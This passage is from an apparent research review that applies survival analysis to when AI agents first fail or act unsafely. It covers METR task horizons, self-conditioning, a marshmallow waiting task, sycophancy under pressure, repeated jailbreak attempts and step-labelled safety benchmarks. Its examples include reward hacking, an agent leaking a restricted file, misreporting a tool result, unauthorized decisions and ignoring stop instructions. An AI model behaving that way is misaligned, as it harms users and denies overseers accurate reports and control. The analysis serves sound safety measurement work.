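Errors in the recorded task lengths have a similar effect. If METR records some tasks as too long and others as too short, the tasks listed at one hour have a mixture of true lengths, which flattens the curve and lowers k. METR relied on an expert's estimate for the 29 percent of tasks that had no usable human time. The problem is worse for long tasks, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR also ignores failed human attempts when calculating lengths, although an attempt abandoned after five hours gives some information about how long the task takes, as a censored run does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness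 check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that including the failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the trend in horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

The difference between humans and agents is also hard to interpret. METR's human curve combines people of different abilities, while each model has its own curve. Even if every person had a constant hazard, combining them would give a k below 1. The human value of 0.37 may reflect a mixture of people as well as a mixture of tasks, so we can't conclude that people are better at recovering from mistakes.

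Nor is it clear that longer tasks involve more of the same work. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the difficulty of each task from which models solve it, and find that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, while it rises fairly steadily at other lengths. Read as a hazard, this would mean that an agent almost stops failing two minutes into a task and starts again at 30 minutes. It seems more likely that the tasks in METR's suite simply happen to be of similar difficulty across that range. (The flat stretch mainly affects the curves of GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models it makes little difference.)

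METR excludes tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. This is a problem for Zhao's test with paired runs, which assumes that a longer task is like a shorter one continued. METR's repeated attempts would otherwise suit the test well. Excluding repetitive tasks also limits what the curve can show about a job like sorting Yue's inbox, where a longer run is mostly more of the same.

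### From failing a task to causing harm

Even a perfect estimate of the hazard of task failure would not give us the hazard of a harmful action. Most automatic scoring would pass an agent that deletes a colleague's files on the way to a correct answer and fail one that stops because the next action looks dangerous. METR does check for *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. It rescores such runs after human review, which puts this kind of misconduct in the same category as honest mistakes.

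The two hazards might not even move in the same direction. An agent that is stuck may be more tempted to look for a way around a restriction, which would make harmful actions most common in hard, drawn-out runs. Or an agent might cause the most harm when it is capable enough to carry out a bad plan. METR's success rates are compatible with both possibilities, so they don't really support the reduction from 86.5 to 40 percent at the start of this section. That calculation takes the value of k for task failures and applies it to harmful actions, over runs in which nobody has measured either.

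### Errors that lead to more errors

An experiment can avoid the problem of unlike tasks by giving the agent the same task throughout and changing only what has happened so far. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with simple arithmetic. The researchers gave a model a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

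If the hazard were constant, that result would require an error rate of at least 4.5 percent per turn. So the hazard appears to rise after the first turn. Differences between runs can't explain the rise, because they can only lower the average hazard. The task may explain part of it, since the first turn adds a number to zero and so requires no real addition. But the accuracy of individual turns kept falling well after the first turn.

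Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model does worse later in a conversation because the conversation is longer or because its own earlier mistakes are in the history. They replaced the model's past answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of inserted errors rose, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but inserted errors still made them less accurate.

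Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, it can't be that some runs were simply harder than others. The result is much stronger evidence of history dependence than any curve fitted to METR's tasks.

Self-conditioning does not imply that the hazard of the *first* error rises, because until then the history contains no errors for the model to imitate. The relevant result for that hazard is the one with a clean history, which shows a rise for small models and almost none for the largest ones over 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters when the event we are timing is more serious than the errors that precede it. An inbox agent might first misread which messages the user wants to keep, then build on that mistake, and only later delete something without approval. The hazard of the deletion could then rise through the run as small mistakes accumulate. Sinha and colleagues did not test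 for anything like this, and wrong sums may be a poor guide to it.

Self-conditioning also depends on the kind of model. Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which were trained with reinforcement learning, didn't show it even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training steers models toward finding the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the history. Another possible reason is that the models work out each turn afresh, since their earlier reasoning is no longer in the conversation. Asking other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context.

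Showing the model only its most recent turns did help. That works for a running total, where the last correct answer contains everything the model needs. In other tasks, dropping earlier turns can remove something important, as compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait.

To study more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. They made these judgments by hand and only for failed runs. An agent that is stuck for some other reason will also repeat itself, so the percentages don't measure how often an early mistake caused the later ones.

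Two papers from 2026 report that agents do worse on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, but the evidence in both is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, a constant hazard predicts 33 percent, but the model succeeded on 22.2 percent. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in their errors. But the constant-hazard formula already counts a run as failed after one error, so a failure to recover can't push success below the prediction. Success could fall below it if first errors become more likely as a task goes on, or if long tasks are harder at every step. On average, though, the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded on 76.3 percent of short tasks, which gives a prediction of about 34 percent for long tasks, but the actual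 average was 50.5 percent on long tasks and 52.1 percent on very long ones.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes that the hazard accelerates, and advises companies to plan for shorter runs than a constant hazard would allow. It reports an average reliability of 61 percent per step and projects success rates of 42 percent at 8 steps, 30 percent at 30 steps and 24 percent at 100 steps. A single agent with that reliability would have only a 2 percent chance of completing 8 steps. The projections would make more sense as an average over a mix of agents, some of which fail almost at once while others rarely fail. If the projections are read as one survival curve, the hazard falls from about 1.5 percent per step between steps 8 and 30 to 0.3 percent between steps 30 and 100.

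## Timing the first lapse in repeated choices and conversations

METR's data show whether an attempt failed but not when, and METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length. An experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues avoids both problems because every run has the same 20 steps. They carried out 84,540 runs with eight language models. The task is a version of the marshmallow test, in which Stanford psychologists offered children one treat right away or a larger reward if they waited.

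At each step the software shows the agent how many minutes have passed, and the agent must answer "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting until the end earns two. The event, or lapse, is eating early. Runs without a lapse are censored at the step budget.

The researchers varied four features of the setup. The agent either saw other agents' choices or did not. Its prompt described it as a child, an adult or a senior, or gave no age. The prompt also described the agent as craving sweets, liking them or being neutral about them, or left the subject out. The agent either had to ask itself questions before answering or could skip them. This makes 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 64 combinations. Testing each combination with each model gives 512 cells, with an average of 165 runs per cell.

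### When the lapses happened

Bogdanov and colleagues report a lapse in 17.6 percent of runs and an "initial" rate of 6.2 percent. The initial rate seems to refer to the first decision, which would then account for 35 percent of all lapses. They place it at "minute 1" but number the steps from 0, so it could conceivably be the second decision. Over the remaining steps, the survival probability falls from 93.8 to 82.4 percent, an average hazard of about 0.7 percent per step, which is a ninth of the initial rate.

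The paper reports an overall lapse rate of 17.6 percent, but the 14,025 lapses it lists are 16.6 percent of the runs. The researchers probably calculated a rate for each of the 512 cells and then averaged the rates, which gave a cell with few runs as much weight as a cell with many. This would explain why the overall rate is exactly halfway between the paper's two "means across cells", one for agents that see their peers and one for agents that don't.

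Averaging also explains the median. Bogdanov and colleagues give a median time of about 17 steps for the runs that lapsed, which is hard to reconcile with a third of them lapsing immediately. It also can't be the median for all runs, because more than half never lapse. The appendix gives the figure as 16.9785. A median of step numbers must be a whole number or end in a half, so this can only be an average of several medians, and 8,693 divided by 512 gives the same four decimals. Most probably, the researchers found the median for each cell, counting runs without a lapse as lasting 19 steps, and averaged the results. The median is then 19 in any cell where most runs never lapse, so the figure of 17 mostly reflects runs that never lapsed.

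The mean survival time of 16.47 steps is more useful. It is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve, or the average run length when runs without a lapse count as lasting to the end. The end must be step 19, the horizon that Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) use in a companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. With a horizon of 20, the 82.45 percent of runs without a lapse would contribute 16.49 steps, already more than the mean. With a horizon of 19 they contribute 15.67, which leaves about 0.8 for the 17.55 percent of runs that lapse. Dividing 0.8 by 0.1755 gives 4.6, so the average lapse came at about step 5.

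In the companion study, which covers only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 12.5 percent of runs lapsed at the start and 24.1 percent lapsed overall. The mean survival time was 14.8 steps and, by the same calculation, the average lapse came between steps 1 and 2.

If this reading of the median is right, the lapses were concentrated in a minority of cells. For the average of the cell medians to fall from 19 to 17, there must be at least 55 cells, out of 512, in which half or more of the runs lapsed. Much of the drop in the average hazard after the first step is then probably due to high-risk runs dropping out, as with agent B. Bogdanov and colleagues plan to release the run logs, which would allow a direct check. In a cell where agents don't see their peers, every run has the same model and prompt, so a mixture of conditions could not explain a hazard that falls within the cell.

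### Effects of the prompt and differences between models

To separate the effects of the conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with one row per step:

log( h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ) = α(t) + β(questions) + β(peers) + β(sweets) + β(age) + β(model)

Each β term depends on which condition the run was in, and α(t) is again a separate constant for each step. The main estimates are:

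| Comparison | β | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 2.157 | 8.65 |
| Senior instead of adult | 1.723 | 5.60 |
| No age instead of adult | −0.102 | 0.90 |
| Likes sweets instead of craving them | −0.807 | 0.45 |
| Neutral about sweets instead of craving them | −1.331 | 0.26 |
| No mention of sweets instead of craving them | −1.439 | 0.24 |
| Must ask itself questions, instead of may | 0.093 | 1.10 |
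| Doesn't see peers, instead of seeing them | −0.009 | 0.99 |

At a step where an "adult" agent has a hazard of 0.5 percent, an otherwise identical "child" agent has a hazard of about 4.2 percent and a "senior" agent about 2.7 percent. Requiring agents to question themselves slightly increased the odds of a lapse, so making an agent reflect before every action does not necessarily make it safer.

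Seeing peers made no detectable difference overall, but the effect differed between models. Manakina and colleagues found that Gemini's odds of a lapse were 22 percent lower when it could not see its peers. The Gemini runs appear to be part of the pooled data, so the other models, taken together, must have had slightly higher odds of a lapse when they could not see their peers. The child persona also had a much larger effect on Gemini, with an odds ratio of 66.

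The regression has a further limitation. Each model only shifts the log-odds up or down by a constant, so the equation gives all eight the same pattern over time. When Bogdanov and colleagues plotted the models separately, the patterns differed:

| Hazard over the run | Models, with number of lapses analyzed |
|---|---|
| Low and nearly flat | GPT-4o-mini (15), Claude 3 Haiku (267) |
| High at the start, then low | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (4,545), GPT-OSS-20B (1,363) |
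| High at the start and again from step 14 | Llama 3.1 8B (2,123), Devstral Small (1,183) |
| Classified differently in different places | Qwen3-235B (934), DeepSeek 3.1 (3,350) |

Fifteen lapses are too few to establish the shape of GPT-4o-mini's hazard curve. The late rise for Llama and Devstral is the most interesting result because dropout can't explain it. At least some of these runs must have become more dangerous toward the end, and a 10-step version of the test would have missed the rise.

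It is less clear whether the length of the run causes the late rise in lapses. The software announces the time, as in "minute 17 of 20", so the agent knows that the end is near. Misunderstandings of the rules also appeared mainly in late lapses. In a 200-step version, the rise might come near step 140 or only in the last few steps.

### What agents wrote before a lapse

Bogdanov and colleagues also collected the last piece of reasoning before each lapse. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, sorted these texts into seven categories that the researchers developed by reading 100 of them. On a sample of 200 texts, its labels agreed well with human labels (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

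In the first six steps, 42.6 percent of the reasons were about impulse or craving. In the last six, only 16.0 percent were, while 42.4 percent weighed costs against benefits and 19.7 percent mentioned fatigue or boredom. The agent contradicted itself, arguing for both waiting and eating in the same text, in 0.8 percent of early lapses and 2.8 percent of late ones.

Each run supplies at most one reason, so the figures compare different runs, and the runs that lapse late may have different personas or models from those that lapse early. The figures therefore don't show that agents get tired. Across all steps, "child" agents mostly gave impulsive reasons and "senior" agents mostly calculated ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think that the models are probably reproducing how people write about self-control, or that the task makes talk of fatigue plausible only after some waiting.

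The contradictions can also be used to check the timing of the lapses. They occur in 1.2 percent of all the reasons, compared with 0.8 percent of the early ones, 2.1 percent of the middle ones and 2.8 percent of the late ones. Because the overall rate is so close to the early rate, roughly 65 to 80 percent of the lapses must have come in the first six steps, which fits an average at step 5 and rules out a median of 17.

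### Conversations under repeated pressure

Li and colleagues timed a more serious lapse, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions from 39 subjects. When the first answer was right, they followed it with up to eight scripted challenges. They counted the first wrong answer as the event and measured time in turns.

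Of the 140 conversations on which they tested a warning system, 88 went wrong within eight turns, at turn 5.7 on average. With a constant hazard and the same number of failures, the average would be turn 3.9, so the hazard must have risen. (The size of this test set is puzzling. The researchers describe it as a fifth of all conversations, which should be more than 900, but 140 is a fifth of the 700 questions.)

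They compared three kinds of survival model:

- A Cox model assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn.
- An accelerated-failure-time model assumes that each feature stretches or compresses the time to failure.
- A random survival forest averages many decision trees and assumes no particular shape.

The Cox models, the accelerated-failure-time models and the forest ranked conversations by risk about equally well. Given two conversations, they identified the one that would fail first about 85 to 87 percent of the time. The Cox models' predicted probabilities were much less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.34, compared with about 0.18 for the accelerated-failure-time models and 0.19 for the forest.

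Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to the Cox model's assumption that effects are constant over time, which did not hold for sudden changes in the user's messages. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the Cox forecasts were worse than using no information. Giving every conversation a 50 percent chance of survival at every turn would produce an error of only 0.25. A mistake in calculating the forecasts seems at least as likely. One of the accelerated-failure-time models also has an error of exactly zero at turn 8, which is implausibly low.

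The best-known finding from this work comes from Li and colleagues, who measured the distance in meaning between each user message and the previous one, and added up these distances over the conversation. A sudden jump went with a much higher hazard (for GPT-4o, about 4.7 times as high per unit of distance), but a large accumulated total went with longer survival. They suggest that models adapt to gradual change.

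But the user never really changes the subject. Every follow-up challenges the same answer, so the distance only reflects differences in wording between scripted messages. A large jump may just mean that the next message was more forceful. The accumulated total also grows with every turn, so if an analyst summarizes it over the turns before a failure, conversations that last longer will have higher totals for that reason alone. The paper calls accumulated change protective, but contradicts this elsewhere by using the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as its high-risk group, with a median survival of only 4.2 turns.

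The warning system, based on an accelerated-failure-time model, raised an alert before 76 percent of the failures and in 19 percent of the conversations that stayed correct. Because 63 percent of the conversations failed, most alerts were followed by a failure. If only 1 percent of conversations failed, about 4 percent of the system's alerts would be followed by a failure.

### Newer models and longer conversations

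Eight scripted turns may not be enough to show how a model behaves under pressure. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for up to 25 turns. A second model played a mistaken user and adapted each objection to the tested model's last reply. In one set of 100 questions, each question assumes a stereotype, and the event is the model's first endorsement of that stereotype as a general truth. The first turn contains no objection, so there are four objections by turn 5 and 24 by turn 25. The last column shows what a constant hazard, estimated from the first five turns, would predict for turn 25.

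| Model | Gave in by turn 5 | Gave in by turn 25 | Constant-hazard forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 21% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 55% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 62% | 96% |

The forecast is far too high for three of the models and too low for the fourth. GPT-5.6 Terra had no failures in the first five turns of 100 conversations, which gives an upper limit of about 3 percent for its failure rate over those turns. Even at that limit, a constant hazard would produce failures in only 16 percent of conversations by turn 25. The model had 20 failures, half of them between turns 6 and 10, just after a five-turn test would have ended.

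For the three other models, the hazard fell as the conversation went on. Tang and colleagues emphasize that the share of failures rises with the length of the conversation, but that share is cumulative, so it cannot fall. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in on 9 of 100 questions in the first five turns and on one of the remaining 80 in the last five. The model may hold its position more firmly as the conversation goes on, or the questions that were easiest to get wrong may already have dropped out. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge in these tests, which makes its own results less certain.

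Fixed scripts may also understate the risk. On a second set of questions, which contain false factual claims, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in by turn 5 in 50 percent of conversations with the adaptive user and in 20 percent with a fixed script. Results like those of Li and colleagues could therefore be quite different with a user who responds to what the model writes.

Failures came late in another test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *FIGS* (2026) reports that 6 percent of the failures were in the first of five replies and about 31 percent were in the last. These figures include repeated failures in the same conversation, so they are not hazards, but the pattern is the opposite of the waiting task, where many failures came early. One obvious reason is that pressure has to build up in a conversation, whereas the marshmallow in the waiting task is there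 from the start.

The timing also depends on training. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted Kaplan–Meier curves for small models that handle images and text, over dialogues of up to ten turns. Their multi-turn training delayed the first unsafe reply. Ordinary fine-tuning on single exchanges raised the smaller model's pass rate on multi-turn safety tests from 13 to 22 percent, while fine-tuning on whole dialogues raised it to 42 percent.

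### Repeated attempts at one request

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) gave three small models 60 harmful requests, up to ten times each, and recorded the attempt on which a model first complied with each request. Each attempt apparently began a new conversation, so time is measured in attempts rather than turns.

| Model | Still safe after 5 attempts | Still safe after 10 attempts |
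|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 97% | 93% |

Topol describes the hazard as falling for Phi-3 Mini and roughly constant for the other two, although Llama complied with only six requests and Qwen with four. He says Phi-3 Mini's safeguards weaken during the first six attempts and suggests resetting the conversation during them. If every attempt already starts afresh, a reset can't help, and the model can't become safer or less safe from one attempt to the next. In that case, the hazard for each request is constant, the average falls only through dropout, and Phi-3 Mini is a real example of agent B.

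The medians here are also misleading, but for the opposite reason to those in the waiting task. Topol gives a median of two attempts for Phi-3 Mini, although 57 percent of requests had still not succeeded after five. The median evidently leaves out the requests that never succeeded.

The earlier paper *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* also counts fresh answers to a single prompt, and gives a lower bound on how many a user can expect before an unsafe one. Time in an agent run is instead measured by how far the agent has gone, with each step building on the last.

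### From these experiments to agents with tools

A lapse in the waiting task harms no one and breaks no rule, because the instructions allow the agent to eat whenever it likes. An agent whose prompt describes a child who craves sweets may just be playing the part. When the prompt mentioned neither age nor sweets, nearly all runs lasted to the end. The large coefficients for age and craving therefore measure how easily a prompt can lead an agent to give up the bigger reward, not how often an agent disobeys.

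Opportunities for a lapse are also distributed differently in these experiments than in agent runs. The waiting task has the same temptation at every step, and the conversations include a new objection at every turn. An agent sorting an inbox may perform hundreds of harmless searches before it reaches a step where it could delete something. Its hazard per step depends heavily on how often such steps occur, which none of these experiments measured. Counting opportunities instead of steps might make the results easier to apply to agent runs.

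Even for the waiting task, 20 steps are too few to predict the lapse rate in longer runs. If all the lapses came from high-risk conditions that would produce few further lapses, the rate over 200 steps would be little more than 17.6 percent. If the average hazard after the first step stayed at 0.7 percent per step, the rate would be 76 percent, and a continued late rise like those in Llama and Devstral would push it higher. The models in that experiment are also old, and the results for newer models in conversation give no reason to expect hazard curves to share one shape.

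In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) applied survival analysis to agents with tools and found that agents carried out more of a harmful task when the request was spread over several turns than when it came in a single message. But they measured time by the number of plans a simulated user tried, so their survival analysis doesn't show at which step of a run an agent first does something unsafe.

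## Test sets that mark the first unsafe step

In the waiting task, the time of a lapse is clear because the agent writes "I eat the marshmallow". An agent that leaks a file may find it, copy it, plan to share it and only then send it, and a researcher fitting a survival model has to choose one of those steps as the time of the event. Several test sets from 2026 contain agent runs in which people or language models have marked the unsafe steps. These help show how to time an event, but most of them can't be used to estimate a hazard rate.

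### DreamGuard's labeling rules

*DreamGuard* tests its safety filter on four existing collections of runs, which required labeling the first hazardous step of each unsafe run. One collection already had step labels. For the other three, GPT-5.1 proposed a step, two people reviewed it independently, and the team then settled any disagreements. The reviewers looked for the first action that would cause a concrete hazard, the same definition applied earlier to the inbox run. The action has to cause the hazard by itself, given what has happened in the run so far. If the log doesn't show clearly which step that was, the run keeps its "unsafe" label but is left out of all timing measures.

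The two reviewers chose the same step in 80 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the collection, and were within one step of each other in 90 to 95 percent. This is good agreement, but the runs are short. In ASSE-Security, the collection with the most disagreement, runs average fewer than six turns, so it is not very hard to be within one step. Both reviewers also started from the same GPT-5.1 suggestion, which may have increased their agreement.

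Leaving out the unclear runs is sensible when scoring a filter, but it could bias a hazard estimate. Harm that builds up gradually is probably the hardest to date, so leaving these runs out may remove more of those failures than others. Survival analysis can keep the runs by treating them as *interval-censored*. If reviewers agree only that the event came somewhere from step 8 to step 12, the run contributes the probability S(7) − S(12) to the likelihood.

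The reviewers also looked at what happened after each action, which makes the first unsafe step easier to identify. But if the step budget runs out just after an unsafe action, its consequences may never appear in the log, and a reviewer may record the run as clean. The estimated hazard would then be too low in the last few steps.

### Three other test sets

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that go wrong on ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. It marks every risky step, 978 in all, or about 2.3 per risky run. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two turns in each run, the one with the earliest sign of danger and the "trigger" turn, after which the harm would be irreversible. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels whole runs as safe or unsafe and classifies the cause and the harm, but does not mark individual steps.

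| | Runs | Length | Who labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINTBench | 430 risky, 166 safe | 24.0 steps on average | A model inserts the failures; three people accept or reject each synthetic run | All three agreed on 71% of candidate runs |
| PASTABench | 1,139, all risky | Built to lead up to a trigger turn | GPT-4o, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, then people | Kappa of 0.76 between the models; people agreed with 90% of labels |
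| ATBench | 497 unsafe, 503 safe | 9.0 turns on average | Automatic labels, which five reviewers corrected | 67% to 85% on type of cause or harm |

None of the agreement figures measures how often two labelers independently picked the same step. HINTBench's figure measures agreement on whether to keep a run, and ATBench's measures agreement on categories. PASTABench reports one kappa for labels that cover both timing and risk type. DreamGuard's figures are therefore the most informative about timing.

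HINTBench also contains only clear cases, while real logs would include many runs that reviewers disagree on. Wang and colleagues discarded all 331 synthetic candidates on which their three reviewers disagreed, as well as the 131 that all three rejected.

Marking the first unsafe step in thousands of real runs would probably require language models. Wang and colleagues tested models on finding the risky steps and counted an answer as correct if it was within three steps of the right one, so up to seven steps in a 24-step run could count. On a scale where 100 is perfect, trained people scored about 90 and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored about 61. Newer models may do better. The models were also worse at telling risky runs from safe ones when the researchers cut each risky run just after its first risky action, with the best score falling from 80 to 64. They seem to rely on what happens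 after that action, as DreamGuard's reviewers may have.

Testing a model on labels it helped write creates another problem. In PASTABench, GPT-4o drafted the timing labels and also had the best score for stopping a run at the right moment (41 percent), slightly ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Drafting the labels may have raised its score, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second labeler, scored only 24 percent.

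### One leak with three possible dates

The DreamGuard paper gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each action looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. In a similar run, with invented step numbers, an agent preparing a briefing for an outside supplier reads a price list marked "restricted" at step 4. At step 9 it writes in its plan that it will attach the list without asking anyone, and at step 15 it sends the email.

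| Event | Step | Matching definition | Result of a 10-step test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The read | 4 | PASTABench's earliest sign | Event at step 4 |
| The decision | 9 | ForesightSafety-SAGE's earliest unsafe decision or tool call | Event at step 9 |
| The send | 15 | DreamGuard's first hazard; PASTABench's trigger | Censored at step 10 |

(ForesightSafety-SAGE is a larger test of agents, discussed below.)

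Defining the event as an earlier step also increases the number of events. Suppose that in 100 such runs, 40 agents read the price list, 15 decide to send it and 12 send it. The risk per run is then 40, 15 or 12 percent, depending on which step counts as the event. Many of the 40 did nothing wrong, since reading the price list may have been part of the job. In PASTABench, the earliest sign needn't be an action by the agent. In one example, it is a warning from the computer system that some files are critical, and the trigger is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation.

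The step where the agent sends the file is the best one to mark for estimating how often harm occurs, while the step where it decides to send the file is more useful for designing an early warning. But the decision step can be identified only if the agent writes its decision down. If two agents both send the file at step 15, one that keeps its plans out of the log would appear to go wrong later than one that records them.

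An example in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. An agent is helping to close out a building permit. At turn 1 it looks up records showing that the building still has to pass a fire-safety reinspection. At turn 2 it prepares a summary claiming that it found no discrepancy. At turn 3 it marks the permit as final. Jia and colleagues date the first unsafe behavior to turn 3. Under HINTBench's rules, misreporting what a tool returned counts as a failure, so the first unsafe step would probably be turn 2. That would move it from the second half of a four-turn test to the first half.

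### What selection does to the timing

ATBench is split almost evenly between safe and unsafe runs by design, because the researchers build safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. They say the set does not measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely. If 1 percent of deployed runs were unsafe, using ATBench's unsafe share as the risk per run would overstate that risk by a factor of about 50.

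Medical researchers often study equal numbers of sick and healthy people. They can't use such a sample to estimate how common the disease is, but a logistic regression can still estimate how much a factor such as smoking shifts the odds of having it. In principle, researchers could use a balanced set of agent runs to estimate how much compaction or earlier errors shift the odds of an unsafe run. But this works only if the unsafe runs in the set are representative of real ones, and most of them are synthetic.

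In HINTBench, a model writes a safe run, and the pipeline then picks one to three points where it inserts a failure. The timing of the failures therefore reflects how the pipeline picks those points. If it put one failure at a random step in each 24-step run, and an analyst used only the risky runs, the hazard would appear to rise from 4 percent at step 1 to 8 percent at step 12 and 100 percent at step 24, because every run in the set has to fail somewhere. PASTABench has the same problem because every run leads up to a trigger.

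Short runs also can't show late onset. ATBench includes delayed failures, in which an early part of the run sets up something harmless, such as a permission, that a later part exploits. These failures are a good test of whether a filter keeps track of earlier steps, but the runs average nine turns, so the typical delay can be only a few turns. None of these sets could reveal a change like agent C's at step 500, or the kind of real incident, covered later, in which harm began after hundreds of steps.

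### More than half in the first two turns

ForesightSafety-SAGE comes closer to what a survival model needs, because Jia and colleagues ran actual agents and recorded the safe runs as well as the unsafe ones. They tested 12 models on 1,072 scenarios, each under two versions of the instructions, for a total of 25,728 runs. The tools were simulated, and each run lasted at most four turns. GPT-5.4 played a user who pressed the agent to cut corners, adapting its messages to what the agent had already done. On average, 47.1 percent of runs were unsafe.

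The researchers then studied 170 of the unsafe runs closely. In 93 of them (54.7 percent), the first unsafe behavior came in the first two turns, which the researchers describe as "before extended interaction".

The 54.7 percent figure does not mean that the hazard is highest at the start. It is the share of failed runs that failed in the first two turns, and it leaves out the runs that never failed. Since no run could exceed four turns, the first two turns are half of the longest possible run, and a constant hazard would produce about the same figure.

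To turn the counts into hazards, we need to know how many runs the 170 unsafe runs came from and how many runs ended safely along the way. The table uses invented numbers for both. In each row, 93 runs have their first unsafe step in turns 1–2 and 77 in turns 3–4.

| Runs tested | Ended safely after turn 2 | Hazard in turns 1–2 | Still at risk in turns 3–4 | Hazard in turns 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
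| 200 | 0 | 46.5% | 107 | 72.0% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 4.7% | 1,907 | 4.0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 4.7% | 907 | 8.5% |

A count of 93 failures followed by 77 can come from a rising hazard or a slightly falling one, depending on the total number of runs. If no run ends early, the two hazards are equal when there are about 541 runs, of which 31 percent are unsafe. The hazard rises if the unsafe share is higher.

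In fact, 47.1 percent of all runs were unsafe. If the 170 runs are typical of the unsafe ones, 25.8 percent of all runs went wrong in the first two turns, and 28.7 percent of the remaining runs went wrong in the next two. The second figure would be higher if any runs ended safely before turn 3. There is no sign here that the risk is concentrated at the start, but the difference between the two rates is too small to be conclusive. A constant hazard would put 57.9 percent of failures in the first two turns, and with only 170 runs, that is within sampling error of the observed share.

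Even if the average hazard stays level, the hazard is probably rising within many runs. The models differ greatly, from under 10 percent unsafe runs for the two Claude models to over 80 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, so the average should fall as runs of the less safe models drop out. One likely reason for such a rise is that the simulated user keeps up the pressure and changes tactics whenever the agent holds back.

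The 170 runs may not be typical, though. They include 50 from Llama, two from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10 from each of seven other models, which suggests a quota. The early share ranges from none of Gemini 3 Flash's 10 runs to nine of GPT-4o-mini's. These differences may come from the scenarios rather than the models, since nine of GPT-4o-mini's 10 failures involved misjudging its authority, while eight of Gemini's involved losing sight of the goal or the consequences.

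How early a failure can happen depends on its type. All six unauthorized decisions came in the first two turns, but all four cases in which an agent ignored an instruction to stop came later. An agent can't ignore such an instruction until someone gives it, so it would make more sense to measure the time to this kind of failure from when the instruction arrives.

There is also some doubt about which runs were unsafe. When pairs of people reviewed 160 runs, they agreed with each other on 80 percent. Individual reviewers agreed with the main judge, GPT-5.4, 78 percent of the time.

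### Four turns against ten

Jia and colleagues also ran 180 of the scenarios twice, once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of 10, using five models:

| Type of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe, 4-turn limit | Unsafe, 10-turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors that build up | 35 | 22 | 28 |
| Drifting from the original goal | 35 | 22 | 22 |
| All others | 110 | 34 | 39 |
| Total | 180 | 78 | 89 |

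This allows a rough estimate of the hazard beyond turn 4, if we assume that the longer runs were continuations of the shorter ones. In the first four turns, 78 of 180 runs went wrong, an average hazard of 13.2 percent per turn. Of the remaining 102, another 11 went wrong in the next six turns, or 1.9 percent per turn. At a constant 13.2 percent per turn, 76 percent of runs would have been unsafe by turn 10, but the actual figure was 49 percent.

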